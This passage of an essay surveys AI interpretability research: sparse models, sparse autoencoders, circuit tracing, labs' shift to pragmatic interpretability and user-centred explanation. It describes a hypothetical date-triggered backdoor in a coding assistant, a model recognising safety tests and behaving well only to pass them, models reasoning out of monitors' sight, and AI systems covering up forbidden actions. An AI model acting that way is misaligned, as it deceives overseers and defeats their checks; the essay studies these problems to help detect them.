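Another circuit determined whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This confirmed prediction is better evidence that they understood the circuit than a plausible description alone would be.

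Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models offer a better balance between ability and readability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A researcher also needed about a day to understand each circuit they studied closely, even though the tasks were simple.

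Later work suggests that people can read these models in finer detail. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have a meaning of their own, which is not true of ordinary networks. This finding does not reduce the compute that sparse models need.

Gao and colleagues have also begun to train sparse models alongside ordinary ones and translate between the two models' activations, so that people could study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. If that works, everyday use would not require the extra computation of running sparse models. But Rudin's original objection would apply again, because the sparse model would be a simpler stand-in that might misrepresent the network people rely on.

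Rudin does not claim that readable alternatives exist for everything. In 2026 Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, wrote that nobody yet knows how to build a readable large language model. She has worked on high-stakes applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, where much of the data comes in tables with meaningful columns. The argument that readability sacrifices too much performance is strongest for language, and for tables on which foundation models clearly perform better.

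In 2018 Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Such a rule would probably stop a health service from using TabICL for the cardiovascular screening described above, but it would not affect chatbots. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Regulators could adopt that rule without first deciding whether interpretable models are generally as accurate as black boxes, and it would show people how much accuracy, if any, they gain from a model they cannot read.

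## Explaining a network by its internal mechanism

Because there are no readable chatbots, anyone who wants to understand one has to study an existing network. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a network's internal parts and computations produce its behaviour. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic compared this to turning a compiled program back into source code. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes their hope that this work would explain known safety problems, reveal new ones and perhaps predict problems in models that nobody had built yet.

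### The case for looking inside

Suppose a company tests two coding assistants on 10,000 tasks, and both write safe code every time. The first writes safe code for every other prompt too, but the second adds a security hole whenever the prompt mentions a date after 2027, and none of the test prompts did. The company cannot tell them apart unless somebody thinks to test later dates. A researcher who traced how the second assistant produces its code might find a component that responds to dates and changes the code, without having guessed the trigger beforehand.

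Tests can also fail because a model recognises them. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, and found a rate of 0%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. More tests of the same kind would have had the same problem.

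In principle, knowledge of the mechanism could answer questions that such tests leave open. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) treats understanding a network as the ability to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. Someone who knows how a calculator adds can confidently predict its answer to a sum that nobody has tried on it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers want similar grounds for confidence in neural networks.

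To provide them, an explanation must cover everything that could affect the behaviour in question. If researchers understood 95% of the second coding assistant, the part that responds to dates might be in the other 5%. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the failures that tests miss.

### Splitting activations into features

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering as three steps: divide the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions.

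The obvious parts of a network are its units, or neurons, but many of them seem to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers therefore look for directions instead of studying single neurons. A layer's activations are a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each neuron. In this field, a feature is usually a direction in that space that corresponds to something recognisable.

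Suppose a layer of the mushroom network has only two neurons, and its direction for "ring on the stem" is v = (0.6, 0.8). If a photograph produces the activations h = (1.2, 1.6), the strength of the feature is

h · v = 1.2 × 0.6 + 1.6 × 0.8 = 2

Even a two-dimensional space contains many directions, so a layer could represent more features than it has neurons. Researchers call this superposition. It would explain why some neurons are confusing, because each one would help represent several features.

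To separate the features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It rewrites the activations as a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

f = ReLU(W h + b)

ĥ = D f + c

Here f is the list of feature strengths, ĥ is the rebuilt version of h, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights W and D and the constants b and c. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. The loss is

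L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the squared error in reconstructing the activations. The second adds a penalty for each active feature, scaled by λ.

Suppose the mushroom network also has directions for "white gills", (1, 0), and "wood grain", (0, 1). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could then come from a ring with a strength of 2, or from white gills with a strength of 1.2 and wood grain with a strength of 1.6. Both combinations reproduce the activations perfectly, but their strengths add up to 2 and 2.8. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.20 and 0.28. Training therefore favours the ring, but only because the SAE's designers assumed that few features are active at once. The ring is the wrong explanation if the photograph shows white gills on a wooden table.

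Researchers or language models then label each feature based on the inputs that activate it most strongly. The label is a hypothesis and may be wrong about what the feature does in the rest of the network.

### Tracing and testing a circuit

A label such as "wood grain" does not show whether the network uses the feature, which might be active on every photograph of a table without affecting later layers. To find out, researchers intervene by changing the activations partway through a run and letting the remaining layers finish the computation. For example, they could replace h with h − αv, where v is now the wood-grain direction and α sets the size of the change. If wood grain causes the output "edible", the score for "edible" should fall, and it should fall less when they subtract a random direction of the same length. By repeating such tests on many components, researchers can work out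 which ones affect each other and link them into a circuit.

One of the first circuits that researchers traced in a language model, which Barez and colleagues include in their history of the field, deals with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, gets this right. The components in their circuit are attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier words to later ones. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the circuit contains 26. Its main steps are:

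1. Some heads detect that "John" has appeared twice.
2. Other heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it directs later heads away from "John".
3. Those later heads pick out the remaining name and copy it, which raises the score for "Mary".

Wang and colleagues found an average gap of 3.56 between the network's scores for the two names, which corresponds to giving "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John". They then replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages over similar sentences, so that those heads no longer carried information about who had done what. The gap shrank to about 3.10, 87% of its original size. The 26 heads therefore account for most of the behaviour on sentences of this type.

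When the researchers disabled the heads that copy the name in step 3, the gap should have collapsed, but it fell by only about 5%. Other heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying. From this test alone, one might have concluded that the disabled heads were unimportant, although they did most of the copying in the intact network. If disabling a component has little effect, that is therefore only weak evidence that the component is unimportant.

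The circuit also falls far short of explaining GPT-2 small. It covers one kind of sentence and leaves out what the layers of neurons between the heads contribute. The 87% figure does not rule out other circuits that would fit as well.

### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) identifies four uses of the word "mechanistic". The narrow technical sense requires a claim about causes, while the broad technical sense covers any study of a model's internals. The other two senses are cultural. "Mechanistic interpretability" can mean either the whole field of interpretability or a particular movement that formed separately from the older community of researchers who interpret language models. For example, showing that a layer's activations contain enough information to tell nouns from verbs is mechanistic in the broad technical sense, but it is mechanistic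 in the narrow technical sense only if the research also shows that the network uses that information.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, give a stricter definition, with four criteria:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself, and not about the rest of the system, such as the procedure that picks a word from the network's scores.
- **Ontic.** It refers to real entities inside the network.
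- **Causal-mechanistic.** It gives an unbroken chain of steps from cause to effect, rather than a correlation or a general law.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The GPT-2 circuit comes close to meeting all four, though the unexplained layers leave gaps in the chain. LIME's explanation of the death cap photograph fails the second and third, because its weights for "table" and "mushroom" describe how the output responds and do not correspond to anything inside the network. SAE features are harder to judge. They come from a second network that imitates the original network, so they are real entities in the original only if that network uses those directions.

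A printout of every weight and every operation also seems to meet the four criteria, although nobody would learn much from it. The criteria identify the right kind of explanation but don't separate good ones from bad ones. For that, Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the virtues by which philosophers of science compare theories, including simplicity and predictive power. OpenAI's account of how a sparse model counts brackets had predictive power, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake on very long lists. Simplicity is harder to assess. The GPT-2 circuit has three steps but 26 heads, so whether it is simple depends on which one counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider defining simplicity clearly to be one of the field's unfinished tasks.

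### Full understanding as the goal

Mechanistic interpretability researchers disagree about how much of a network they should try to explain. The more ambitious ones want to understand networks as completely as possible.

Its supporters compare this with how programmers find bugs. A programmer can print a few values and guess the rest, but each experiment reveals little and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's state directly and can expose several false assumptions at once. Supporters think a full account of a network would help in the same way when two hypotheses predict the same visible behaviour, as with the two coding assistants.

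They also expect future AI systems to be very different from current ones, so a safety technique that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. Knowing why a technique works makes it easier to predict when it will fail.

Supporters can also point to progress. OpenAI's sparse models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as one that took 26 attention heads of 64 channels each in GPT-2 small. The comparison is not quite fair, since OpenAI trained its models to be readable and GPT-2 small is an ordinary network. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests that supporters have devised. Supporters take this to mean that the field has room to improve and can measure its improvement, though a sceptic could equally conclude that the goal is far away.

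The main objection, similar to Lillicrap and Kording's, is that a large model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold a complete explanation in mind. Supporters could aim instead to answer any particular question about the network, given enough time. But a reliable answer would still require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere in the network that makes it wrong. The backup heads in GPT-2 small show how easily such structure can make an answer wrong, even in a small model. Supporters accept that full understanding may be impossible, but think the possible benefits justify the attempt.

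### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its goal. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its work by measurable progress on them. The team, led by Nanda, does not say that ambitious research should stop and cannot rule out that it would succeed with more time.

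Their experience with SAEs was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how accurate an SAE had to be before it was useful.

The errors were larger than they looked. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an SAE's reconstruction usually made the model only as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even less than a hundredth, of the computing power. This estimate applies to the SAEs of 2024. A circuit made of SAE features needs SAEs at several layers, which could make the loss worse. Bushnaq argued that researchers hid the problem by the way they reported results, because they treated a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 like a rise from 4.5 to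 5.0, although the first sets a model back much further.

The team learned more from applying SAEs to specific tasks. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable SAE features would work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, which would have linked interpretability directly to robustness. Nanda and colleagues report that this prediction was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

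In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that SAEs perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, but are good at suggesting hypotheses when researchers do not know what they are looking for. The simpler methods include linear probes, which are single directions fitted to labelled examples, and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to or subtract from the activations. The mushroom developer could use a probe to check whether her network detects wood, but an SAE might have given her the idea of checking.

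A steering vector also rescued the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's researchers recorded the model's activations on a prompt saying that it was in a test and on one saying that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted the difference while the model took the misalignment tests:

h′ = h − α (h_test − h_user)

The measured rate of misalignment rose from 0% to about 8%. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being in a test, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of how often it would misbehave with real users, but it does show that the 0% was wrong. Nanda stresses that attempts to understand models almost completely contributed nothing to this result, which needed only a subtraction based on a pair of prompts.

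He and his colleagues recommend that researchers test their ideas on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for their real goal. A proxy is worth using only if success on it would convince researchers that they had made progress towards that goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that he and his colleagues never explain how a researcher would notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. The objection is serious because Anthropic's misalignment test was a proxy that had stopped tracking what it was meant to measure.

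*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects instead to how pragmatic researchers judge interpretability methods. These methods take extra effort, but the researchers compare them with methods that never look inside the network. Only work that does better in this comparison continues, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. This objection matters only to people who value understanding for more than its immediate uses, as the ambitious side does.

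### Anthropic follows

Anthropic's interpretability team had long pursued the ambitious programme of breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

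One of his reasons is that what models write may soon reveal less about them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If more of the reasoning happens in the activations, people who want to catch misbehaviour will have to monitor those directly.

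Another reason is that AI systems have already misbehaved in serious ways. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what drove its decision, and its internals may hold evidence about both. The team also continues basic research, but now studies models at several levels of abstraction. For example, some of its newer tools describe activations in ordinary sentences, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one of them.

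The disagreement is partly about time. Some defenders of ambitious research call a project promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of work, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. A team that has to explain last month's cyberattack needs results sooner. A company can reasonably put most of its researchers on urgent problems while others pursue the longer project, but meanwhile it has no complete explanation to rule out hidden faults in the models it is using now.

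### A second look at neurons

Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, several researchers published evidence that ordinary neurons may be easier to understand than the field had believed. If so, researchers could skip sparse autoencoders and the errors they introduce.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. He now estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a newer language model, about 90% of neurons have one main job when strongly positive, and likewise when strongly negative. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas began with one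 idea and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and what one considers a single job.

His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested a related model more systematically in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model ran, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since the description "American states" would probably pass it for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, a model used the descriptions to simulate neurons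 word by word when they were strongly active. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that such a repair could achieve.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for seemingly unrelated prompts about a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it promoted the word "John", as in John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a description of one neuron rarely explains a whole answer.

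These findings make the ambitious goal look more achievable than it did in December 2025, but most of the measurements are averages. Suppose one in 100,000 of the second coding assistant's prompts contains a date after 2027. Removing the components that produce the security hole would hardly change the assistant's average loss, so they could be among the 92.2% of activations that seem not to matter. To rule that out, researchers would have to explain the weak activations as well as the strong ones.

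## Fitting explanations to the people who use them

Suppose researchers managed to explain every neuron in a bank's network, including weak activations. A woman whose loan application the bank had rejected would still not know what to do next, because she would have to find the few facts about her case in an enormous document. Some researchers conclude that an explanation can only be good for a particular person, who has a question and wants to do something with the answer.

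The best argument for this view is that every event has more causes than anyone could list. Anyone explaining an event has to leave out nearly all of them, and which ones to leave out depends on what the listener already knows and wants to know, not just on the facts about the event. The psychologist Denis Hilton made this point using the grammar of the verb "explain", noting that someone explains something *to someone*.

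### How people explain things to each other

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, including Hilton's work. Miller complains that most AI researchers rely on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. He argues that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

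One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the first. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the listener expected her to leave it closed, but not if the listener expected her to turn on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain that equally well. Miller calls what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil".

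He applies this to an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. If a user asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" and not "spider", a good answer is that the animal has six legs, not eight. That answer is useless to someone who expected "fly", because flies also have six legs. This user needs to hear that the animal has two eyes, while flies in the program's table have five. The right explanation depends on which label the user expected, even when the picture and the program are the same.

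Contrasts can make explaining easier, because only the difference between the two cases matters. But people often don't state the foil, the case they are comparing against, so a program has to ask for it or guess, perhaps by assuming that the user expected the usual result. Some philosophers also deny that every why-question has a foil, because they think people who are merely curious want to know the whole chain of causes.

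Explanations are also selective. Hilton's diagram of the causes in a short story about a fatal car accident contained more than 20 events and 30 causes, but people usually mention only one or two causes, and they favour unusual ones. The 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger required both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" seems the better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch. Statistics alone rarely satisfy people. A student who wants to know why she got 50% in an exam learns little from hearing that most of the class did too.

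Finally, explanations are part of a conversation. In one experiment, participants read a police report about someone charged with assault after a school fight, then explained his behaviour to a partner. They chose causes they thought the partner did not already know. In another, participants predicted a student's grades from the hours he studied. Adding irrelevant facts about him made their predictions less extreme, apparently because they assumed that everything they were told mattered. A bank that lists 30 factors in a rejection letter may therefore weaken the effect of the two that decided the case.

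This is good evidence about how people explain things to each other. Much of it concerns human behaviour and everyday events, so applying it to software requires a further inference. It also shows what people prefer, which may not be what serves them best. When the psychologist Tania Lombrozo described a patient's symptoms to participants, many preferred to attribute them to a single disease even when the figures she gave made a combination of diseases more likely. A system that explained things the way people do would make the same mistake.

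### Simplified models and everyday explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare the technical methods with Miller's findings and conclude that most of them do not produce explanations in the everyday sense. Methods such as LIME produce a simplified model of the network, which someone who knows where it fails can use to answer "what if" questions. Mittelstadt and his co-authors call such a model a do-it-yourself kit for explanations, which leaves a recipient such as a loan applicant to work out the explanation herself.

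A credit applicant might learn that her salary counted heavily against her, but not what salary hers was compared with. LIME can grey out part of a photograph, but a salary can't be left blank if the credit model requires one, so someone has to choose another salary for the comparison. A different choice could make her own salary look more or less important, so she can't interpret this contrastive explanation without knowing which salary was used.

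Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer methods that state the contrast explicitly, such as counterfactuals. They are not neutral, since the three of them had proposed counterfactual explanations two years earlier. They admit that a counterfactual offers only one alternative, which may not be the one the person cares about. An applicant who is told by letter to earn more, but cannot, will want to reply, so the researchers call for interactive methods that let people question and contest a decision.

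Their criticism is convincing when the explanation is for lay people, but much less so when it is for a developer, who may want the kind of kit they describe.

### One refused loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank's network rejects a loan application from a woman who has worked for the same employer for four years. She left the box for years of employment blank, and the bank's software recorded it as zero. The network would have approved the loan if she had entered 4. At least four people might want an explanation.

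| Person | Question | Useful explanation | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Why did the bank refuse me, and what would change its answer? | "We would have approved the loan if your form had shown four years with your employer." | Correct the form and apply again |
| Developer | Is the system working as intended? | The software turns blanks into zeros before the network receives them. | Fix the software |
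| Bank's auditor | How many decisions did this affect? | The bank refused 270 of the 600 applicants who left the box blank. With the correct figures, the network would have approved 140 of them. | Have the bank reopen those cases |
| Regulator | Did the bank follow the law? | A summary of how the system decides, how the bank checks it and what the bank tells applicants | Order the bank to change its practices |

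None of these explanations can replace the others. The sentence that helps the applicant is true but covers only one form, so the auditor cannot tell from it that the fault affected 139 other people. Nor can the developer tell whether the fault lies in the software or in the network. The applicant cannot tell from the auditor's figures whether she is one of the 140. The regulator may need details that the bank regards as trade secrets, which the Court of Justice allows companies to give to an authority instead of the customer.

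*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) and *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describe a demonstration that IBM researchers built around a similar case. A data scientist gets an interpretable model of the system's overall behaviour. A loan officer, who makes the final decision, sees similar past customers and whether they repaid. The customer learns which factors would have changed the result. The demonstration illustrates the idea well, but it is not an experiment, so it does not show that these explanations would help any of the three make better decisions.

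An explanation can also help one person but be nearly useless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) gives the example of telling a loan applicant that she was refused because her profile resembled that of another refused applicant. A developer can use this explanation to check the model, but it gives the applicant nothing to act on.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest several reasons why people need different explanations. Someone looking for bias needs to know the general patterns, while someone contesting a decision needs the reasons for that decision. A nurse at a bedside may have only seconds to read an explanation that a scientist could study for hours. Experienced people can also take in more information at once. Doshi-Velez and Kim present these as hypotheses that researchers should test.

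### Three levels of evaluation

If an explanation is good only for some purpose, the obvious test is whether it serves that purpose. Such tests can be expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses real users and a real task. For example, researchers could see whether doctors diagnose patients more accurately with explanations than without. A bank could send explanations to rejected applicants and count how many succeed on their next attempt. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare a system's explanations with ones that people have written.
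- **Human-grounded evaluation** uses people but simplifies the task. Volunteers might read an explanation and an invented loan application, then predict what the network will decide. The wolf and husky experiment was roughly of this kind, since students judged a classifier that nobody planned to use.
- **Functionally-grounded evaluation** uses no people. Researchers measure a proxy for quality instead, such as the number of rules in an explanation.

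The simpler levels depend on evidence from the more demanding ones. Counting rules is a reasonable way to compare explanations only if experiments have already shown that shorter lists help people similar to the intended users. Even then, a three-rule summary might help volunteers predict a network's decisions very well without showing applicants how to get a loan. Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise recommend that researchers treat properties such as brevity and stability as hypotheses to check separately for each task.

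### Actionability

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by what it enables people to do. They call work actionable if it produces insights about an AI model that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. By "actions" they mean decisions that people would not have made without the insight. Fixing the bank's software would count, but publishing a second paper about the same neurons would not, because its goal is still interpretability.

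Actionability has two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action. "Our method could help banks" is vague, while "stop turning blanks into zeros" is a change a developer can make the same day. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action helps. The bank would have such evidence if it made the change, approved more of the applicants who had left the box blank, and found that they repaid as reliably as other borrowers.

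Work can score high on one dimension and low on the other, as when researchers propose a precise way to check a scientific model but nobody has tried it. Orgad and colleagues value early research on circuits, including the study of how GPT-2 small picks out "Mary", as groundwork, but they rate it low on both. One project that scores high on both extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters.

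The computer scientist David Bau defends research driven by curiosity on the grounds that nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. Orgad and colleagues accept this argument and do not require every project to have an immediate use. But even researchers who set out to be useful often fall short. Of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

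The definition is demanding because it includes the words "would not have made otherwise". If ordinary software testing would have found the blank-box fault just as quickly, an explanation that revealed it changed nothing. Researchers therefore need to compare explanations with simpler alternatives as well as with other explanations. The definition is lax in another respect, because a false explanation can also satisfy it by persuading a bank to remove a useful question from its form. The bank would discover the mistake only through validation that measured the right outcome.

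### What researchers and practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues looked at how far current research meets such standards. They collected 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences from 2023 to 2025 and had a language model answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed.

| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
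| Demonstrates a concrete benefit, such as debugging a model | 76% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Defines its explanatory objective formally | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

Most researchers therefore claim a practical benefit without testing explanations on people. These claims can be true, since a developer can use an explanation to improve a model without a user study. But few papers could show that an explanation helped a doctor or a loan applicant.

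The smaller percentages are uncertain. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. If 12% of its answers to every question were wrong, it would report user studies in about 12% of papers even if there were none. The error rate probably varies between questions, but 25 checks spread over 20 questions are too few to estimate it for each one. The sample also leaves out conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a smaller check of one computer-vision and one language-processing conference, just under 20% of papers claimed a user study.

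Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, reported a much lower figure. Of the 18,254 papers they found with keywords related to explainability or interpretability, 128, or 0.7%, reported a study with people. Part of the gap is probably because they included any paper with the right keywords, while Moshkovitz and colleagues kept only papers mainly about explainability. The true share depends on which papers one thinks should have had a user study, but it is low by either count.

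Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked the 34 researchers and practitioners in their survey about their goals. The most common were to enhance trust and to understand patterns in data (58.8% each), followed by debugging models (52.9%). Only 8.8% mentioned complying with regulations. The two most common difficulties were not knowing how to check an explanation's quality and having trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users (44.1% each). Fitting explanations into their existing work was a struggle for 38.2%.

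Twenty of the 34 aimed to increase trust, but only four had run a user study to check whether their explanations were correct. The others may have had no way of knowing how users would react or whether any added trust was deserved.

The survey had only 34 respondents, so its figures are imprecise. The 44.1% would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points even if the respondents had been a random sample, which they were not. About 71% worked in academia, so the results may not apply well to banks or hospitals. People who had found explanations useful may also have been more willing to take part, which could have inflated the share who said that explanations helped them. But this does not obviously account for the number who could not check an explanation's quality.

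### Useful falsehoods

The most serious objection to judging explanations by their usefulness is that a false explanation can be useful, especially to whoever gives it. Suppose the bank tells half of its rejected applicants the real reason and sends the other half a reassuring but false letter saying that the month was unusually competitive. If fewer people complain about the false letter, a bank that judges explanations by the number of complaints will send it to every rejected applicant.

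Miller, who advocates fitting explanations to people, writes that if the goal is to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is right could sometimes matter more than telling them its true cause. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this as a danger, because a company could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting its decisions.

Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that faithfulness is usually necessary but rarely sufficient, because an explanation must also suit its purpose. For instance, a faithful counterfactual may describe a change the applicant can't make, such as becoming younger. A saliency map may correctly highlight a breast lesion that the radiologist had already found, but not help her decide what to do about it.

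They make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output. A warning that an answer is probably wrong can help such a user without describing how the model works, although the warning must still be accurate. Miller also calls truth necessary but not sufficient. His condition is weaker, though, because it accepts facts that the listener merely considers likely, so the soothing letter might meet it.

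This reply answers the objection, provided that people check faithfulness separately from usefulness. The four explanations of the refused loan include different facts, but all are true of the same system, so an explanation can be tailored without being falsified. Tests of usefulness will catch some falsehoods, such as a letter that wrongly gives the applicant's income as the reason, because following its advice would not get her the loan. But nobody acts on a letter that attributes the refusal to a competitive month, so the falsehood goes unnoticed unless someone puts a 4 in the box and runs the network again.

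## Testing instead of explaining

Putting a 4 in the box and running the network again is a test. The applicant learns what she needs to know from the result, without anyone having to explain how the network works. Some philosophers and machine-learning researchers think that tests could do most of what people want from explanations. If they are right, regulators should put less effort into demanding explanations and more into demanding good tests.

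### Explanation as a means to an end

Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that interpretability is often only a means to another end, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. People who complain of a "black box problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem itself, so they overlook other solutions. Krishnan recommends discussing the ends directly wherever possible.

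Suppose a bank wants to know whether its network treats women worse than men. It can run 1,000 real applications through the network twice, changing only the applicant's sex the second time. If 30 decisions change, the bank has found discrimination without examining the network's weights. This test would miss a network that infers sex from other facts, such as occupation, but the bank could check for that by comparing rejection rates for women and men with similar finances.

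The argument is weaker when someone wants the explanation itself, as when a refused customer has a legal right to one. It also requires people to state their aims precisely enough to test for them, which Doshi-Velez and Kim doubt is possible for safety or fairness. Krishnan's advice is sound wherever a good test exists, but her argument doesn't establish how often one does.

### The comparison with medicine

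Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for decades, although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had good evidence that the drug helped. If such evidence is enough for a drug, it is hard to see why a network that detects disease should also have to be explained.

Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because more of these people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison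 group.

On this view, preferring a readable model to a more accurate one can kill people. Suppose 1,000 of the people a hospital screens have cancer. If a black box detects 90% of the cancers and a readable model detects 87%, the hospital will miss 30 more cancers by choosing the readable model.

Defenders of testing can also argue that hospitals in the pneumonia case could have used the networks to find patients who needed more than the usual care, but not to decide whom to send home. Regulators could enforce such limits by approving each network only for tested uses, much as they approve a drug only for particular conditions. This is a good rule, but somebody must first notice that the data do not fit the decision, and in this case that took a readable model.

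A drug trial assigns patients to treatments at random and counts how many recover. A test on held-out data only compares a network's outputs with recorded answers, which is more like showing that a drug kills bacteria in a dish. People who compare network testing with medicine usually accept this difference and want hospitals to run proper trials of networks too. The analogy therefore supports trusting a network that has passed such a trial, but not one that has only scored well on old scans.

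Aspirin is also the same molecule in every hospital, whereas a network's inputs vary with the equipment and local staff habits. The network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays could fail in a hospital that labels its films differently. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it may undermine efforts to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to get the best decisions from clinicians and machines together. If a network classifies a lung as healthy but the doctor sees a shadow, she has to decide which of them is wrong, and the network's average accuracy helps her little with this patient. A less accurate model could then lead to better care if doctors were better at spotting its mistakes, though only a trial could show whether they are.

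Finally, the comparison with drug trials assumes that a model, like a pill, works the same way whether or not it is being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognised a test, so the comparison is least reliable for the most capable models.

### Running the system at will

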